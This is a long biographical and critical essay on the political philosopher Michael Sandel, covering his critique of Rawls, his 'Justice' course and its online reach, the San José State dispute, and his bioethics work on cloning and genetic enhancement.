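# Michael Sandel: political philosopher and public teacher of justice

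## Education and the critique of liberalism, 1971–1998

Michael Sandel (born 1953) is an American political philosopher who has taught at Harvard University since 1980. He made his name by criticizing John Rawls, the leading liberal philosopher of the day, and later reached a far larger public through his course "Justice" and books on markets, merit and genetic enhancement. Much of that later work returns to a question he took up as a graduate student, whether a state can decide what is just without taking a view on how people ought to live.

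### From Pacific Palisades to Harvard

Sandel lived in a suburb of Minneapolis until he was thirteen, when his family moved to Los Angeles. In 1971, as student body president of Palisades High School, he got Ronald Reagan, then governor of California and a neighbour, to debate him in front of the school. He told the story in the Harvard Gazette's *People want politics to be about big things* (2016). The governor's office ignored his letter, but his mother had read that Reagan liked jelly beans, so Sandel bought six pounds of them and talked his way past the state troopers outside Reagan's house to deliver them. About 2,000 students came to the debate, nearly all of them well to Reagan's left. Sandel asked the hardest questions he could think of about the Vietnam War, the United Nations, Social Security and votes for eighteen-year-olds, and "didn't lay a glove on him". Reagan changed nobody's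 mind, but he listened, took the questions seriously and answered with good humour, and the students were almost charmed.

Sandel came to philosophy late. At Brandeis University, where he took his BA in 1975, he tried a first-year course in political theory but understood little of it. He wrote his undergraduate thesis on the decline of the American political party, and spent the summer of 1974 in a newspaper's Washington bureau, following the Watergate hearings. When he went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship, he had still not chosen between journalism, politics, law and academic life. There he began an economics paper on whether economists could build a concern for equality into their standard models of social welfare. His philosophy tutor, Alan Montefiore, told him that anyone serious about equality had to read Kant. So on his first winter vacation, in Spain, Sandel read Kant, Rawls, Robert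 Nozick and Hannah Arendt in the mornings and worked on the paper with a friend later in the day. He never finished the paper. He explained to Spencer (2010), in *Freedom and Justice*, that he had come to think that economics, whose rigour had attracted him, rested on utilitarian assumptions that economists seldom stated or defended.

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher who had just written a large book on Hegel, arrived in Sandel's second year to take up the chair in political theory. Sandel studied Aristotle with him, went to all his seminars, and wrote his doctorate under him at Balliol College. Hegel had complained that Kant's morality was too abstract, and had described people as having a particular history and situation. Sandel saw that he could raise the same complaint against Rawls, who had learned from Kant. In a 2007 Big Think interview, *Whose work are you watching?*, Sandel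 called Taylor his hero and also credited him with showing him the tension between the universal principles of the Enlightenment and the republican, romantic and religious traditions. In these recollections, Sandel talks more about the authors and debates Taylor introduced him to than about Taylor's own doctrines.

Sandel dates his arrival at Harvard to 1980. The University of Athens' *Michael Joseph Sandel* says he received his doctorate while already teaching there, and Harvard Law School's faculty page, *Michael Sandel*, dates the degree to 1981. Some biographies give 1981 for the appointment and 1985 for the degree. Sandel's dissertation attacked John Rawls's book. Soon after the new assistant professor moved into his basement office, Rawls telephoned, gave his name, spelled out the surname, and invited him to lunch.

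### Rawls and the veil of ignorance

Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. At the time, most English-speaking moral philosophers leaned towards utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Rawls objected that some rights are too important to trade away for greater total welfare, and he offered a method for deciding which principles a just society should follow.

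In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose the rules of the society they will live in from behind a "veil of ignorance". None of them knows her own wealth, health, talents, race, sex or religion, or what she values in life. They do know in general terms how societies work, and that certain "primary goods" will be useful to them whatever their plans turn out to be. Rawls held that whatever they agree on will be fair, because nobody can bend the rules to her own advantage. According to a 1984 review in Partisan Review, he expected them to choose equal basic liberties for everyone and the "difference principle", which permits social and economic inequalities only when they improve the prospects of the worst-off group.

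People behind the veil do not know their income, their religion or what they think a good life is. It is easy to see why they should not know their income. Rawls excludes the other two because he thinks a just state leaves people free to choose their own ends, so its principles cannot depend on any one idea of which ends are best. In his phrase, the right is prior to the good. Philosophers call the resulting view liberal neutrality, meaning that the state should not favour any conception of the good life.

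Sandel found much of this attractive. He told Spencer that Rawls had eloquently expressed the liberalism that Sandel more or less held growing up, and he has always accepted Rawls's arguments against leaving the distribution of income to the market. But he objected to the neutrality and to the picture of a person that Rawls used to support it.

### The unencumbered self

*Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), which grew out of Sandel's dissertation, starts from the chooser behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Sandel argued that if someone can choose principles of justice without knowing what she cares about, she must exist apart from her aims and loyalties. Rawls accepted as much when he wrote that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it". Sandel called this the unencumbered self. Her faith, family ties and country are things she has and could in principle give up, not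 part of what she is.

Sandel then denies that people are like this. A person is a daughter, a citizen, and a member of a people with a certain past, and she did not choose these ties. Sandel argues that they partly define her, and that because of them she may owe some people "more than justice requires or even permits", a phrase Partisan Review quotes from the book. He thinks a person without such ties would lack character and moral depth, and would be no freer. This argument relies on moral experience, so it works for readers who feel bound by loyalties they did not choose and cannot dismiss the feeling as confusion. A determined liberal can still reply that such ties bind only those who endorse them on reflection. Sandel has not refuted that reply, though he has shown what a liberal must give up to make it.

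Sandel next turns one of Rawls's own principles against him. Rawls described the difference principle as an agreement to treat the distribution of natural talents as "a common asset". But talents belong to individuals from birth, and Partisan Review asks what entitles the parties behind the veil to treat them as common property. A gifted violinist did nothing to deserve her gift, so perhaps she has no special claim to everything it earns. It does not follow that everybody else has a better claim. It would follow if she and the others already belonged to a community whose members share one another's luck, but Rawls's separate, freely choosing selves have no such community to start from. So the redistribution that both Rawls and Sandel wanted presupposes the kind of unchosen tie that Rawls's theory left out. This seems to be the most original part of the book, because even a reader who rejects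 Sandel's whole psychology must still explain where the common claim comes from.

Critics have answered that Sandel misread Rawls from the start. They describe the veil as a "device of representation", a way of picturing fairness that people can use without believing that anyone can actually shed their commitments. A hostile notice in the Mises Review makes this point bluntly. It quotes Sandel's rejoinder that his objection rests on the closing part of *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls describes the moral person directly, but the reviewer thinks Sandel took those lines out of context. Sandel gives a stronger answer in his later work. He argues that even if people can set aside their deepest convictions when they think about justice, the thought experiment is persuasive only if they have a reason to do so. In 1971 Rawls had answered that the free choice of ends is what is most fundamental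 about us.

The book appeared at about the same time as Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* and Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice*, and commentators grouped the three authors with Taylor as "communitarians," critics of liberalism who stress community and inherited ties. Sandel has resisted the label ever since. He told the Harvard Gazette that it suggests justice is whatever a community happens to believe, and that on this view the segregated South would have been just. In *12 Questions with Michael Sandel*, he told Bruno and Swadley that the quarrel over rights versus community had stalled and deserved to. He was interested instead in whether anyone can define and defend rights without presupposing some conception of the good life.

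### Political, not metaphysical

Rather than defend the Kantian self, Rawls argued in essays of 1980 and 1985, and then in *Political Liberalism* (1993), that his theory did not need it. The title of the 1985 essay calls justice as fairness "political not metaphysical". He held that people who reason freely will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life, so they should look for principles that each can accept for their own reasons. A Catholic and an atheist may support religious liberty on different grounds, and Rawls called such agreement an "overlapping consensus". The person behind the veil now represented only the citizen. A believer may find it unthinkable in private life to see herself apart from her faith, but in public she claims her rights as a citizen, which stay the same if she converts.

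This concedes much of Sandel's picture of the self but denies that it matters for justice. Sandel replied in a long review of *Political Liberalism* (Sandel 1994), and then in a new chapter for the 1998 edition of *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*. According to *Michael Sandel's Civic Republicanism and John Rawls' Political Liberalism* (2013), the chapter makes the same criticisms. In this reply, Sandel focuses less on metaphysics and criticizes neutrality itself.

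Sandel's main example is abortion. If the Catholic Church is right that human life in the full moral sense begins at conception, then a state that sets the question aside for the sake of civil peace is tolerating killing on an enormous scale. Anyone who calls this reasonable has already assumed that the Church is wrong. Sandel thinks a woman should have the right to decide, but he says that defenders of that right must argue openly that an early fetus differs morally from a child.

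Sandel finds the same structure in the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted national policy to take no side on slavery and to let each territory decide. Lincoln answered that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be indifferent to the result. A follower of Rawls will say that slavery violates the free and equal citizenship implicit in democratic culture. Sandel replies that this argument works today, but that American political culture in 1858 included a Constitution that required the return of fugitive slaves and a Supreme Court that had just denied citizenship to Black Americans. The example is a problem for any liberal who draws principles from the surrounding culture. Rawls can answer that people are free and equal whatever their culture holds, but then he must again defend a moral view of the person, which he had hoped to avoid.

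Sandel also asks why Rawls treats disagreement about the good life differently from disagreement about justice. Rawls concludes that the state must be neutral about the good life because citizens disagree about it. But they disagree just as stubbornly about justice. Libertarians such as Nozick reject the difference principle, yet Rawls does not conclude that the state must be neutral about taxes. He must think that the libertarians have the weaker argument, and Sandel agrees. But if argument can show that, Sandel sees no reason to rule out in advance that it could also show, for example, that homosexuality is morally permissible, and he sketches how such a case would go.

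Sandel's last objection is to "public reason", Rawls's rule that citizens debating fundamental questions should appeal only to political values that all can be expected to accept. Rawls suggested testing an argument by imagining it in a Supreme Court opinion. The abolitionists of the 1830s would have failed this test because they called slavery a sin. Rawls made room for them by arguing that they could have seen their religious appeals as a way to bring about a society that would no longer need such appeals. Sandel reasonably replies that the abolitionists sincerely believed slavery was a sin.

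### *Democracy's Discontent* and civic freedom

In *Democracy's Discontent* (1996), Sandel extended the argument to American history. He claims that the country has lived by two ideas of freedom and has largely given up the more demanding one. On the liberal idea, a person is free when she can pursue her own ends and respects the right of others to do the same. On the older "republican" idea (unrelated to the party), she is free when she shares in self-government and has a meaningful say in the forces that govern collective life. This civic freedom, as Sandel calls it, requires people to know about public affairs, feel that they belong to the community whose fate is at stake, and be able to deliberate about the common good. A government that wants such citizens has to care about their character, so it cannot be neutral.

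Sandel (1997) summarised the history in *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic*, a lecture at Fordham University. In 1940 the Supreme Court allowed a school to expel two Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag, because the state could foster the shared sentiment on which liberty depends. Three years later the Court reversed itself and held that no official may prescribe what is orthodox in matters of opinion. Sandel, who has little enthusiasm for compulsory salutes, is interested in how the Court's idea of freedom had changed, from something that depends on the character of citizens to a set of rights that majorities cannot override.

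The reason for antitrust policy changed in the same years. Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and later Supreme Court justice, had wanted to break up monopolies because they overpowered local democracy. He would even have let Gillette fix the retail price of its razors so that neighbourhood druggists could survive competition from the chains. Thurman Arnold, who ran the government's antitrust division from 1938 to 1943, brought and won more cases than the division had started in its entire earlier history, but his aim was to lower the prices of goods such as pork chops and plumbing. The policy was the same, but it now served people as consumers rather than as citizens.

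Sandel does not deny that Americans gained rights over this period, but he argues that they also came to feel they were losing control of the forces that govern their lives, and that a philosophy of free choice gave them little help in facing large impersonal powers. The two trends coincided, but it is much harder to establish whether one caused the other. In the lecture, Sandel allows that the global economy may have contributed.

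When Sandel spoke at Fordham, the dean of the law school pointed out that women and most Black Americans could not vote in the heyday of republican politics. Sandel agreed, and added that republicans had often defended such exclusions by saying that only some people had the necessary virtue, and that George Fitzhugh had used republican ideas to defend slavery. He thought the ideal could be separated from that record, and cited Horace Mann, who argued for common schools in the 1830s on the ground that every voter needs a civic education. But he admitted that a republic including everyone has more people to mould, and so runs a greater risk of coercing them. Another questioner observed that Sandel could have joined, for different reasons, most of the liberal rulings he criticised. He largely agreed, though he would have upheld a law, struck down in 1985, that gave Sabbath observers their day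 of rest, and would let regulators limit advertisements for sugared cereal on children's television.

The political theorist Dagger (1999), in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, concluded, more harshly, that Sandel relies implicitly on liberal principles and risks undercutting his own position by attacking liberalism so hard. The exchange at Fordham gives that objection some support. Sandel is at least close to the liberals when he says that justice must be able to condemn a segregated community, or when he worries about coercion. Dagger would have him treat liberals as allies.

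The book's most quoted passage today is a forecast. Sandel wrote that as sovereign states and sovereign selves both came into question, a backlash was likely. Its leaders, impatient with ambiguity, would "shore up borders, harden the distinction between insiders and outsiders", and promise to "take back our country". *The pessimist who became a prophet*, an essay in the *Financial Times* (Sandbu, 2026), brought the wording to a new audience. The forecast was partly an observation, since by 1997 Sandel was telling his Fordham audience that attempts to divide "us" from "them" were already recurring. But he correctly predicted that the reaction would grow, at a time when many educated people expected open markets and tolerance to spread together. "I thought there was a lot of hubris," he recalled when he accepted the Berggruen Prize in 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Michael Sandel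 saw it coming*.

Sandbu, a former teaching assistant of Sandel's, admits that he found the arguments too anti-liberal at the time, even a little reactionary. He now thinks his generation should have listened, and he suggested to Sandel that Rawls's philosophy had eased the way for the market-friendly centre-left of Bill Clinton and Tony Blair. Sandel agreed, though he granted that politicians could have drawn a more social-democratic programme from the same books. An academic friend of Sandbu's objected that Rawls had insisted that a just society secure "the social bases of self-respect", and that economics, not Rawls's philosophy, had led politics astray.

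In *The Vulnerability Of The Liberal Neutral State*, the editor Gardels (2026) asked Sandel whether Donald Trump's movement had done what Sandel had urged him and others to do forty years earlier, which was to "infuse politics with moral and spiritual meaning". Sandel said yes, and blamed liberals for having left the language of patriotism and belonging to the right since Reagan's day. He said that when public life loses moral argument, fundamentalism or hyper-nationalism will sooner or later take its place. He still proposes more moral argument as the remedy, and cites same-sex marriage as an example. He thinks Americans came to accept it because they changed their minds about the moral worth of gay relationships, often after talking with their own sons and daughters.

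## The "Justice" course and its worldwide audience, 1980–2024

Sandel could point to his own classroom as a model of that remedy. In 1980 he launched "Justice", an introduction to moral and political philosophy for Harvard undergraduates, in which hundreds of students at a time argued in public about questions such as affirmative action and taxing the rich. The course reached far more people than his books on Rawls, and it is his best evidence that strangers can argue about morality without coercing one another or giving up.

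### The trolley and the show of hands

Sandel opens the course with a runaway trolley heading for five workers on the track. The driver can steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. Sandel asks for a show of hands, and most students say they would turn. When he asks why, they usually answer that it is better for one person to die than five.

That gives him a principle to work with, so he changes the case. There is no side track, but an onlooker on a bridge could stop the trolley by pushing a very heavy man into its path. The numbers are the same, yet hardly anyone will push. Some students explain the difference by saying that pushing means killing with one's own hands, so Sandel puts the heavy man over a trapdoor that opens at the turn of a steering wheel. Others say that the man on the bridge was not involved, and he points out that the worker on the side track had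 not volunteered either. Then he asks about a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs.

By the end of the hour the students have met consequentialist reasoning, which judges an act by its results, and categorical reasoning, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results. *ER22x* (Reich, Nesterko and colleagues, 2014), a study of the later online version, describes how the course designers adapted the classroom exchange for people watching alone. Participants voted on whether it was permissible to divert the trolley. Those who voted yes then had to consider the organ case, and could change their vote. Another question was about torturing someone to find a bomb in New York.

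This method works well for showing people that their beliefs conflict, but it doesn't settle which belief they should drop. A utilitarian can dismiss the reluctance to push as squeamishness. Sandel treats moral reasoning as a movement back and forth between principles and judgements about cases, in which people revise each in light of the other. Rawls had recommended much the same procedure under the name "reflective equilibrium".

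### From Bentham to Aristotle

The readings begin with the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who measured welfare as the balance of pleasure over pain and counted all pleasures on one scale. John Stuart Mill tried to improve on this by distinguishing higher pleasures from lower ones. He thought the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Sandel tests the idea by showing a speech from *Hamlet* next to a parody of it from *The Simpsons*. According to the Harvard Gazette's *How to apply cool-headed reason to red-hot topics* (2024), most students at a recent showing applauded the cartoon, but several defended Shakespeare as more nourishing. If people can enjoy one thing more and still judge the other worthier, Mill needs some standard of worth besides preference.

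The libertarian Robert Nozick comes next. He argued that people own themselves and therefore what they earn, so taxing a basketball star to help the poor resembles forced labour. Kant also held that people may not be used for the general welfare, but he argued this because their ability to govern themselves by reason gives them a dignity that nobody may trade away. He thought an act's moral worth depends on its motive, so a shopkeeper who gives correct change only to protect his reputation does the right thing, but his act has no moral worth.

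When the course reaches Rawls and his veil of ignorance, students often grant that they did nothing to deserve their talents but insist that they worked hard to get into Harvard. Sandel replies that the capacity for effort also depends on upbringing, mentions psychologists who think that first-born children strive harder, and asks the first-borns to raise their hands. In *Justice: What's the Right Thing to Do?*, his 2009 book based on the course, he reports that 75 to 80% of the students raise their hands every time.

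The count of first-borns is weaker evidence than it seems that birth order affects effort. Half the children in two-child families are first-born, as is every only child, so a college that draws on small, prosperous families would have many first-borns even if birth order had no effect. But Sandel is arguing only that students owe part of their success to things they did not do, and students don't choose the size of their families either. He later made this argument the basis of a much broader attack on meritocracy.

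Aristotle comes last. He thought the best flutes should go to the best flute players, because flutes exist to be played well. In his view, deciding who should get a thing requires asking what it is for and which qualities it honours. Sandel's modern case is Casey Martin, a golfer with a circulatory disorder in his leg who sued for the right to ride a cart in professional tournaments. The Supreme Court had to decide whether walking is essential to golf, and in 2001 it ruled for Martin. Sandel suspects that the golfers who opposed Martin were defending the honour of their game, since golf may look less like a sport if players can ride in a cart.

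The order of the readings forms an argument, because students see theories that try to settle justice without judging ways of life run into trouble before they meet one that accepts such judgments. In the book Sandel says openly that he prefers a politics that debates the good life. Jonathan Rauch, reviewing it for the *New York Times*, thought it broke no new philosophical ground but valued it for bringing buried moral concepts into view. Sandel holds back more in the classroom. One first-year told the Gazette that she liked how he asked questions "rather than just lecturing on what he believes". *The return of Justice* (2024), a post on *Love of All Wisdom*, the blog of a philosopher who twice worked as a teaching fellow on the course, rates the course above almost anything else as an introduction to philosophy. It also describes a job interview in which Sandel grilled the applicant on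 Kant and Rawls.

### From Sanders Theatre to Seoul

Sandel taught "Justice" in Sanders Theatre, the largest hall at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Sandel Wins Enrollment Battle* reported that the course enrolled 1,115 students in autumn 2007, more than any other in the College. A year later enrollment had dropped to 858, still the highest in the College. By 2013, more than 15,000 students had taken the course on campus over three decades.

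Harvard filmed the lectures in 2005–06 and began streaming them to its alumni in September 2007. In 2009, the Boston station WGBH made a television series from them and Harvard put them on a free website. Lambert (2009), in *"Justice"—On Air, in Books, Online*, explains that the producers cut each of the 24 fifty-minute lectures to thirty minutes to fit them into twelve programmes. The producer, Loen Kelley, estimated that three-quarters of the material survived. Much of what she cut was detailed discussion of the readings, so television viewers saw nearly all of the dilemmas but less about the philosophers. Other universities had started earlier, and MIT already had material from 1,900 courses online. But most of their films were shot with a single camera and left out the students, while WGBH used three high-definition cameras and included the classroom arguments.

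According to the Gazette, the YouTube recordings had drawn more than 38 million viewers by 2024. This is almost certainly a count of views, so a person who watched all twelve programmes would be counted at least twelve times, and nobody knows how many people finished the series.

Broadcasters abroad bought the lectures and then asked Sandel for new programmes. BBC Four showed eight episodes in 2011, and in 2012 BBC Radio 4 began *The Public Philosopher*, in which he asked a live audience questions such as whether a banker should earn more than a nurse. He later took the programme to India for a discussion of violence against women. In Japan, the public broadcaster NHK had him lead students from China, Japan and South Korea in a debate about history and moral responsibility, including whether people are responsible for what their grandparents' generation did. According to Harvard's biography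 of Sandel on the course website, a debate on corruption on Brazil's Globo network reached 19 million people, and 14,000 attended his lecture in an outdoor stadium in Seoul.

In China, volunteers subtitled the lectures and put them on video sites, and in 2011 the magazine *China Newsweek* named Sandel the most influential foreign figure of the year. Chinese philosophers also took up his ideas, and some of their essays appeared in *Encountering China* (2018). In one, Chenyang Li criticizes him from the opposite side to his liberal opponents in the United States. Li thinks Sandel's idea of community is too thin because it leaves out the harmony among members that Confucians consider central to it.

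In 2013 the course moved to edX, a non-profit that Harvard and MIT had founded to offer free "massive open online courses", or MOOCs. This is the only audience for the course that anyone has measured closely. Reich and colleagues found that 79,787 people registered and 50,044 opened the course materials. Only 8,415 looked at half of the units or more, and 5,442 earned a certificate, about 7% of registrants. Registrants came from more than 150 countries, but roughly 70% already had a university degree. Sandel's team did not much mind the low completion rate, since they wanted to start people thinking and regarded multiple-choice tests as the "least bad" way to grade philosophy at that scale.

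### The letter from San José State

San José State, a public university in California with a diverse student body and a tight budget, wanted to use edX materials in its degree courses. It had tried this in electrical engineering, and Kolowich (2013) reported that students in the edX section passed at a much higher rate than the others. In April 2013 the university announced that it would extend the experiment, and a dean asked the philosophy department to build Sandel's lectures into a course. Students would watch the lectures at home and use class time for discussion. The department refused and explained why on 29 April in *An Open Letter to Professor Michael Sandel* (San Jose State University Philosophy Department, 2013).

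The philosophers objected to buying a finished course whose content they could not control, not to online teaching, which several of them did themselves. They argued that a good teacher knows her own students and adapts to them. Sandel's films illustrated this by showing a professor in live discussion with his class, but students at San José State would only be watching that discussion. They would also be learning about justice from a largely white group at a privileged university. And if many departments bought the same lectures, their students would all hear one view of a subject that depends on disagreement.

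They argued mainly that good online courses cost as much as ordinary ones, and that buying courses from outside saves money only because a university can then replace its professors with assistants. They warned that rich universities would keep real teachers while poor ones showed videos, and wrote that teaching justice this way would be "a cruel joke".

Sandel replied that he only wanted to make his lectures freely available for colleagues to use or ignore. He called the worry about public universities "a legitimate concern that deserves serious debate", and said the last thing he wanted was to undermine teachers elsewhere. According to Higher Ed Dive, he also did not think online courses could replace face-to-face teaching, especially in the humanities. Anant Agarwal, the head of edX, was less conciliatory, telling Lewin (2013) that a MOOC was a "next-generation textbook" and that using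 a chapter of someone else's textbook takes nothing away from a professor.

The comparison is fair if the professor chooses the textbook. The provost said that the faculty did choose and that nobody had forced the course on them, but several philosophers described pressure from above. The department's chair, Peter Hadreas, said that administrators had arranged for the English department to teach the course instead. In his reply, Sandel sided with the philosophers on who should decide, but he did not answer their point about money. A poor university might be tempted to cut staff if it can use a free resource, whatever the resource's maker intends. Sandel's position was odd because he had written sympathetically in *Democracy's Discontent* about Brandeis's efforts to protect neighbourhood druggists from the chains, and a local department now saw him as a similar threat.

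The political scientists at San José State also refused the course, Hadreas told KQED (2013). That summer the university suspended a separate set of online courses, run with the company Udacity, after nearly 80% of the students in remedial mathematics had failed. In November the Academic Senate voted 38 to 2 to ask for an outside review of how the university was governed, according to Picciano in *Academic Leaders at San Jose State University Vote for Resolution*. The rule that the senate passed in December, and the president signed in January 2014, gave the philosophers most of what they wanted. *Technology Intensive, Hybrid and Online Courses and Programs* (San Jose State University, 2013) bars the university from contracting with an outside body to deliver such courses unless the relevant department approves. The letter was only part of the reason for the rule, since the senate was reacting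 to a year of disputes.

### Retirement and revival

The recordings did displace Sandel's own live course at Harvard. He noticed that first-year students were enrolling after watching "Justice" in high school. For a couple of years he tried changing the examples and even the jokes, but he liked the originals better. So some time after 2012 he left the course to "live online" and taught smaller ones, most limited to 200 students.

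Sandel brought the course back in autumn 2024 as "Justice: Ethical Reasoning in Polarized Times", because students had told him that people on campus no longer talked across their disagreements. More than 800 undergraduates came to the early lectures. He hired 32 graduate students to lead 64 discussion groups, many of which met in student residences in the early evening so that the arguments would continue over dinner. He taught the same philosophers but used many new cases. One asked whether a person who wants to relieve suffering in poor countries should become a doctor there, or make a fortune in cryptocurrency and give $50 million to Doctors Without Borders.

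Sandel thinks universities are wrong to try to teach civil discussion by announcing rules for it. He said in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Professor Michael Sandel Wins Philosophy’s Berggruen Prize* that students learn it by doing it. As evidence, he cited a survey in which only 55% of Harvard students said they felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics, compared with 92% in that autumn's course evaluations for "Justice."

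The two surveys seem to have asked different questions, although Sandel said they asked the same one. The 55% matches a result reported in the Harvard Gazette's *A blueprint for better conversations* (2024). That survey covered students in all of Harvard's schools and asked about classrooms in general, whereas an evaluation form asks about one course, which the student has usually chosen. Jasanoff, Laibson and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Classroom Social Compact Committee*, found that 85% of the responses on Harvard's evaluation forms in spring 2024, before "Justice" returned, were positive on this point, but only 35% of that year's graduating seniors agreed that they felt comfortable voicing opposing views in their courses. Sandel's 92% should therefore be compared with the 85%, which reduces his gap from 37 percentage points to 7.

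Jasanoff and colleagues suggest that a few bad experiences may influence a senior's answer about courses in general, and that students may pick courses where they expect others to agree with them. But they also found that large courses score lower. They estimate that a class of 800 would score about half a point below a class of 20 on a five-point scale, so 92% is impressive for a full theatre. Sandel's method may explain it, but students who sign up to argue in front of 800 people may also have been comfortable doing so before they arrived. Harvard could find out by filling the course by lottery and asking the students who lost the same questions.

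## The President's Council on Bioethics and the case against genetic enhancement, 2002–2007

In January 2002 Sandel joined the President's Council on Bioethics, which had eighteen members. President George W. Bush had created it two months earlier to advise him on the ethics of new medical technology, and had told it that it need not reach a consensus. Its members included biologists, doctors, lawyers, a newspaper columnist and several philosophers and theologians, some of them well to Sandel's right. Leon Kass, a physician who taught at the University of Chicago, chaired it until 2005. Edmund Pellegrino then chaired it until 2009, according to The New Atlantis' *On Bioethics in Public*.

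Accounts differ on how long Sandel served on the council. Harvard gives 2002 to 2005, while *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*, a former council staff member's New York Sun review of one of his books, gives 2001 to 2006. He was still a member in May 2005, when he signed a statement in one of the council's papers.

### The cloning report

The council's first subject was human cloning. To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg cell with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. If this worked in humans, a doctor could place the resulting embryo in a womb, where it might grow into a child. A researcher could instead take the embryo apart after about a week for its stem cells, which can become any type of cell in the body.

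In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (July 2002), the members of the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously called for a ban on cloning to produce children but split on cloning for research. Ten recommended a four-year moratorium, and seven, including Sandel, wanted to allow the research under regulation. Baptist Press reported one abstention, and Stephen Carter, a law professor at Yale, is the only member not listed on either side.

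When the President's Council on Bioethics asked its seventeen members about research cloning as a separate question, seven wanted to ban it, three wanted a moratorium and seven would permit it. Ten members therefore opposed starting the research at once, but three of those ten, together with the seven who would permit it, also opposed a permanent ban. Sandel opened his dissent by pointing out that a majority had rejected a ban.

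### Spare embryos and sequoias

Many people who disliked research cloning accepted research on spare embryos that fertility clinics would otherwise throw away. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor who voted for the moratorium, thought that creating embryos for research went significantly further. In his statement for the President's Council on Bioethics, Sandel rejected this distinction. American clinics create more embryos than they implant and discard the rest by the tens of thousands. If it is wrong to create and sacrifice embryos to treat Parkinson's disease, he asked, why is it acceptable to create and discard them to treat infertility?

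Sandel saw little moral difference between fertility treatment, which typically sacrifices embryos, and embryo research, which inevitably does, even if the fertility doctor does not intend any embryo to die and the researcher knows that his will. He concluded that research on embryos created for that purpose, research on spare embryos and fertility treatment that leaves spares are either all morally acceptable or all wrong.

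Sandel's argument works against anyone who approves of what the clinics do. But someone could think that clinics are wrong to create spare embryos and still see nothing wrong in using those about to be discarded, just as a surgeon can transplant a murder victim's organs without approving of the murder.

Whether the practices are morally permissible depends on what an embryo is. Sandel thought it was neither a person nor a thing open to any use. He compared it to an ancient sequoia. A hiker who carves his initials in the trunk fails to respect the tree, although nobody thinks the tree is a person. People may still fell trees in an old forest, but only for sufficiently important purposes, and Sandel thought curing devastating diseases was important enough to justify using embryos.

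Sandel then asked what would follow if an embryo were a person. Taking stem cells from it would be like taking organs from a baby, so the penalty of a million-dollar fine and ten years in prison in a recent anti-cloning bill would be far too light for what was in effect murder. At least half of all embryos in natural pregnancies fail to implant or are otherwise lost. Daniel Foster, a physician on the council, put the worldwide loss at more than 130 million a year. Sandel granted that a high rate of infant mortality would not justify infanticide, but observed that people do not hold funerals for lost embryos or mourn them as they mourn children.

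Gilbert Meilaender, a professor of Christian ethics, gave the strongest reply. He agreed that people are unlikely to grieve for an embryo as they do for a child, but denied that this settles whether to protect it. People have often failed to sympathise with human beings who seemed different from them, and later learned that they were wrong. Sandel's evidence is about feelings, so it is open to this objection. He could have argued from what people do instead. Anyone who believes that more than 130 million people die this way each year should presumably want doctors to look urgently for a way to save them, but hardly anyone asks for that.

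Meilaender also complained that the supporters of research had given no coherent account of when an embryo acquires its full worth. Without one, he doubted that they could limit research to the first few days, since older embryos would probably be more useful to researchers. This objection is harder for Sandel to meet. The sequoia comparison explains how something can deserve respect without being a person, but it does not establish how much respect is due or when that respect requires a prohibition. The seven members of the minority suggested a fourteen-day limit, a register of every cloned embryo and a ban on selling them. Sandel worried about commerce at least as much as about the science, and his own list included licences for embryo research projects and fertility clinics, limits on the trade in eggs and sperm, and measures to stop companies from monopolising stem cell lines.

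In 2005 the President's Council on Bioethics considered four ways of getting pluripotent stem cells without destroying living embryos. In a short statement in the council's *Alternative Sources of Pluripotent Stem Cells*, Sandel accepted two of them, taking cells from embryos that had already died and turning adult cells back into stem cells. He rejected a third, engineering something like an embryo that could never develop into a person. He wrote that embryo research carries a moral burden and that only saving lives or curing devastating diseases can justify it. An entity made to be "wholly disposable" would remove that burden, he argued, so people could use it for any purpose, however trivial.

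Robert George, a legal philosopher at Princeton, found such objections hard to believe when they came from people who supported creating and destroying real embryos. If the engineered growth is not an embryo, nobody is harmed, so Sandel's objection makes sense only if a victimless act can be wrong because of the attitude it encourages. Douglas Melton, a stem cell biologist at Harvard, had dismissed the same proposal on scientific and practical grounds. Sandel and Melton taught a Harvard course together on the ethics of biotechnology, and Sandel later taught about artificial intelligence too.

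### What is wrong with enhancement

Sandel had worked out this kind of objection in *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, a paper he wrote for the council in December 2002. Enhancement means using medicine or genetics to improve healthy people instead of curing disease, and the council's members had been uneasy about it for months without agreeing on why. Sandel starts by granting its defenders the points they usually have to argue for, that it is safe and fair. If a muscle drug is perfectly safe and every player can have it, but using it still seems wrong, neither danger nor unfairness can be the reason.

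Sandel developed the argument in an Atlantic essay, *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004). He rejected the fairness objection because some athletes have always had better genes than others, and nobody thinks this makes sport unfair. Growth hormone raises a different problem. American regulators had recently approved it for healthy boys who would otherwise stay under five feet three inches, and if parents of slightly taller boys buy it too, everyone pays and nobody gains an advantage. A government could respond by taxing the buyers and subsidising the poor, but Sandel thought this would leave unanswered the main question of whether parents should feel compelled to spend a fortune on making healthy children a few inches taller.

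Sandel also rejected the argument that parents who choose a child's genes take away her freedom. No child chooses her own genes, he argued, so the alternative to her parents' choice is chance. He added that concern for children's freedom cannot explain why people are uneasy when adults enhance themselves. His first answer is too quick. Genes left to chance reflect no one's plans, but parents who have paid for a musical daughter probably have plans for her, and she will have to live with their expectations. Kurtulmuş (2018), in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, notes that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas seems to think that all genetic enhancement violates a child's autonomy.

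Sandel also took seriously the familiar objection that enhancement weakens human agency. When a batter hits seventy home runs on steroids, some of the admiration shifts "from the player to his pharmacist". But he thought the deeper danger was too much agency, a wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our desires. He called this wish the drive to mastery and argued that it makes people lose sight of the giftedness of life.

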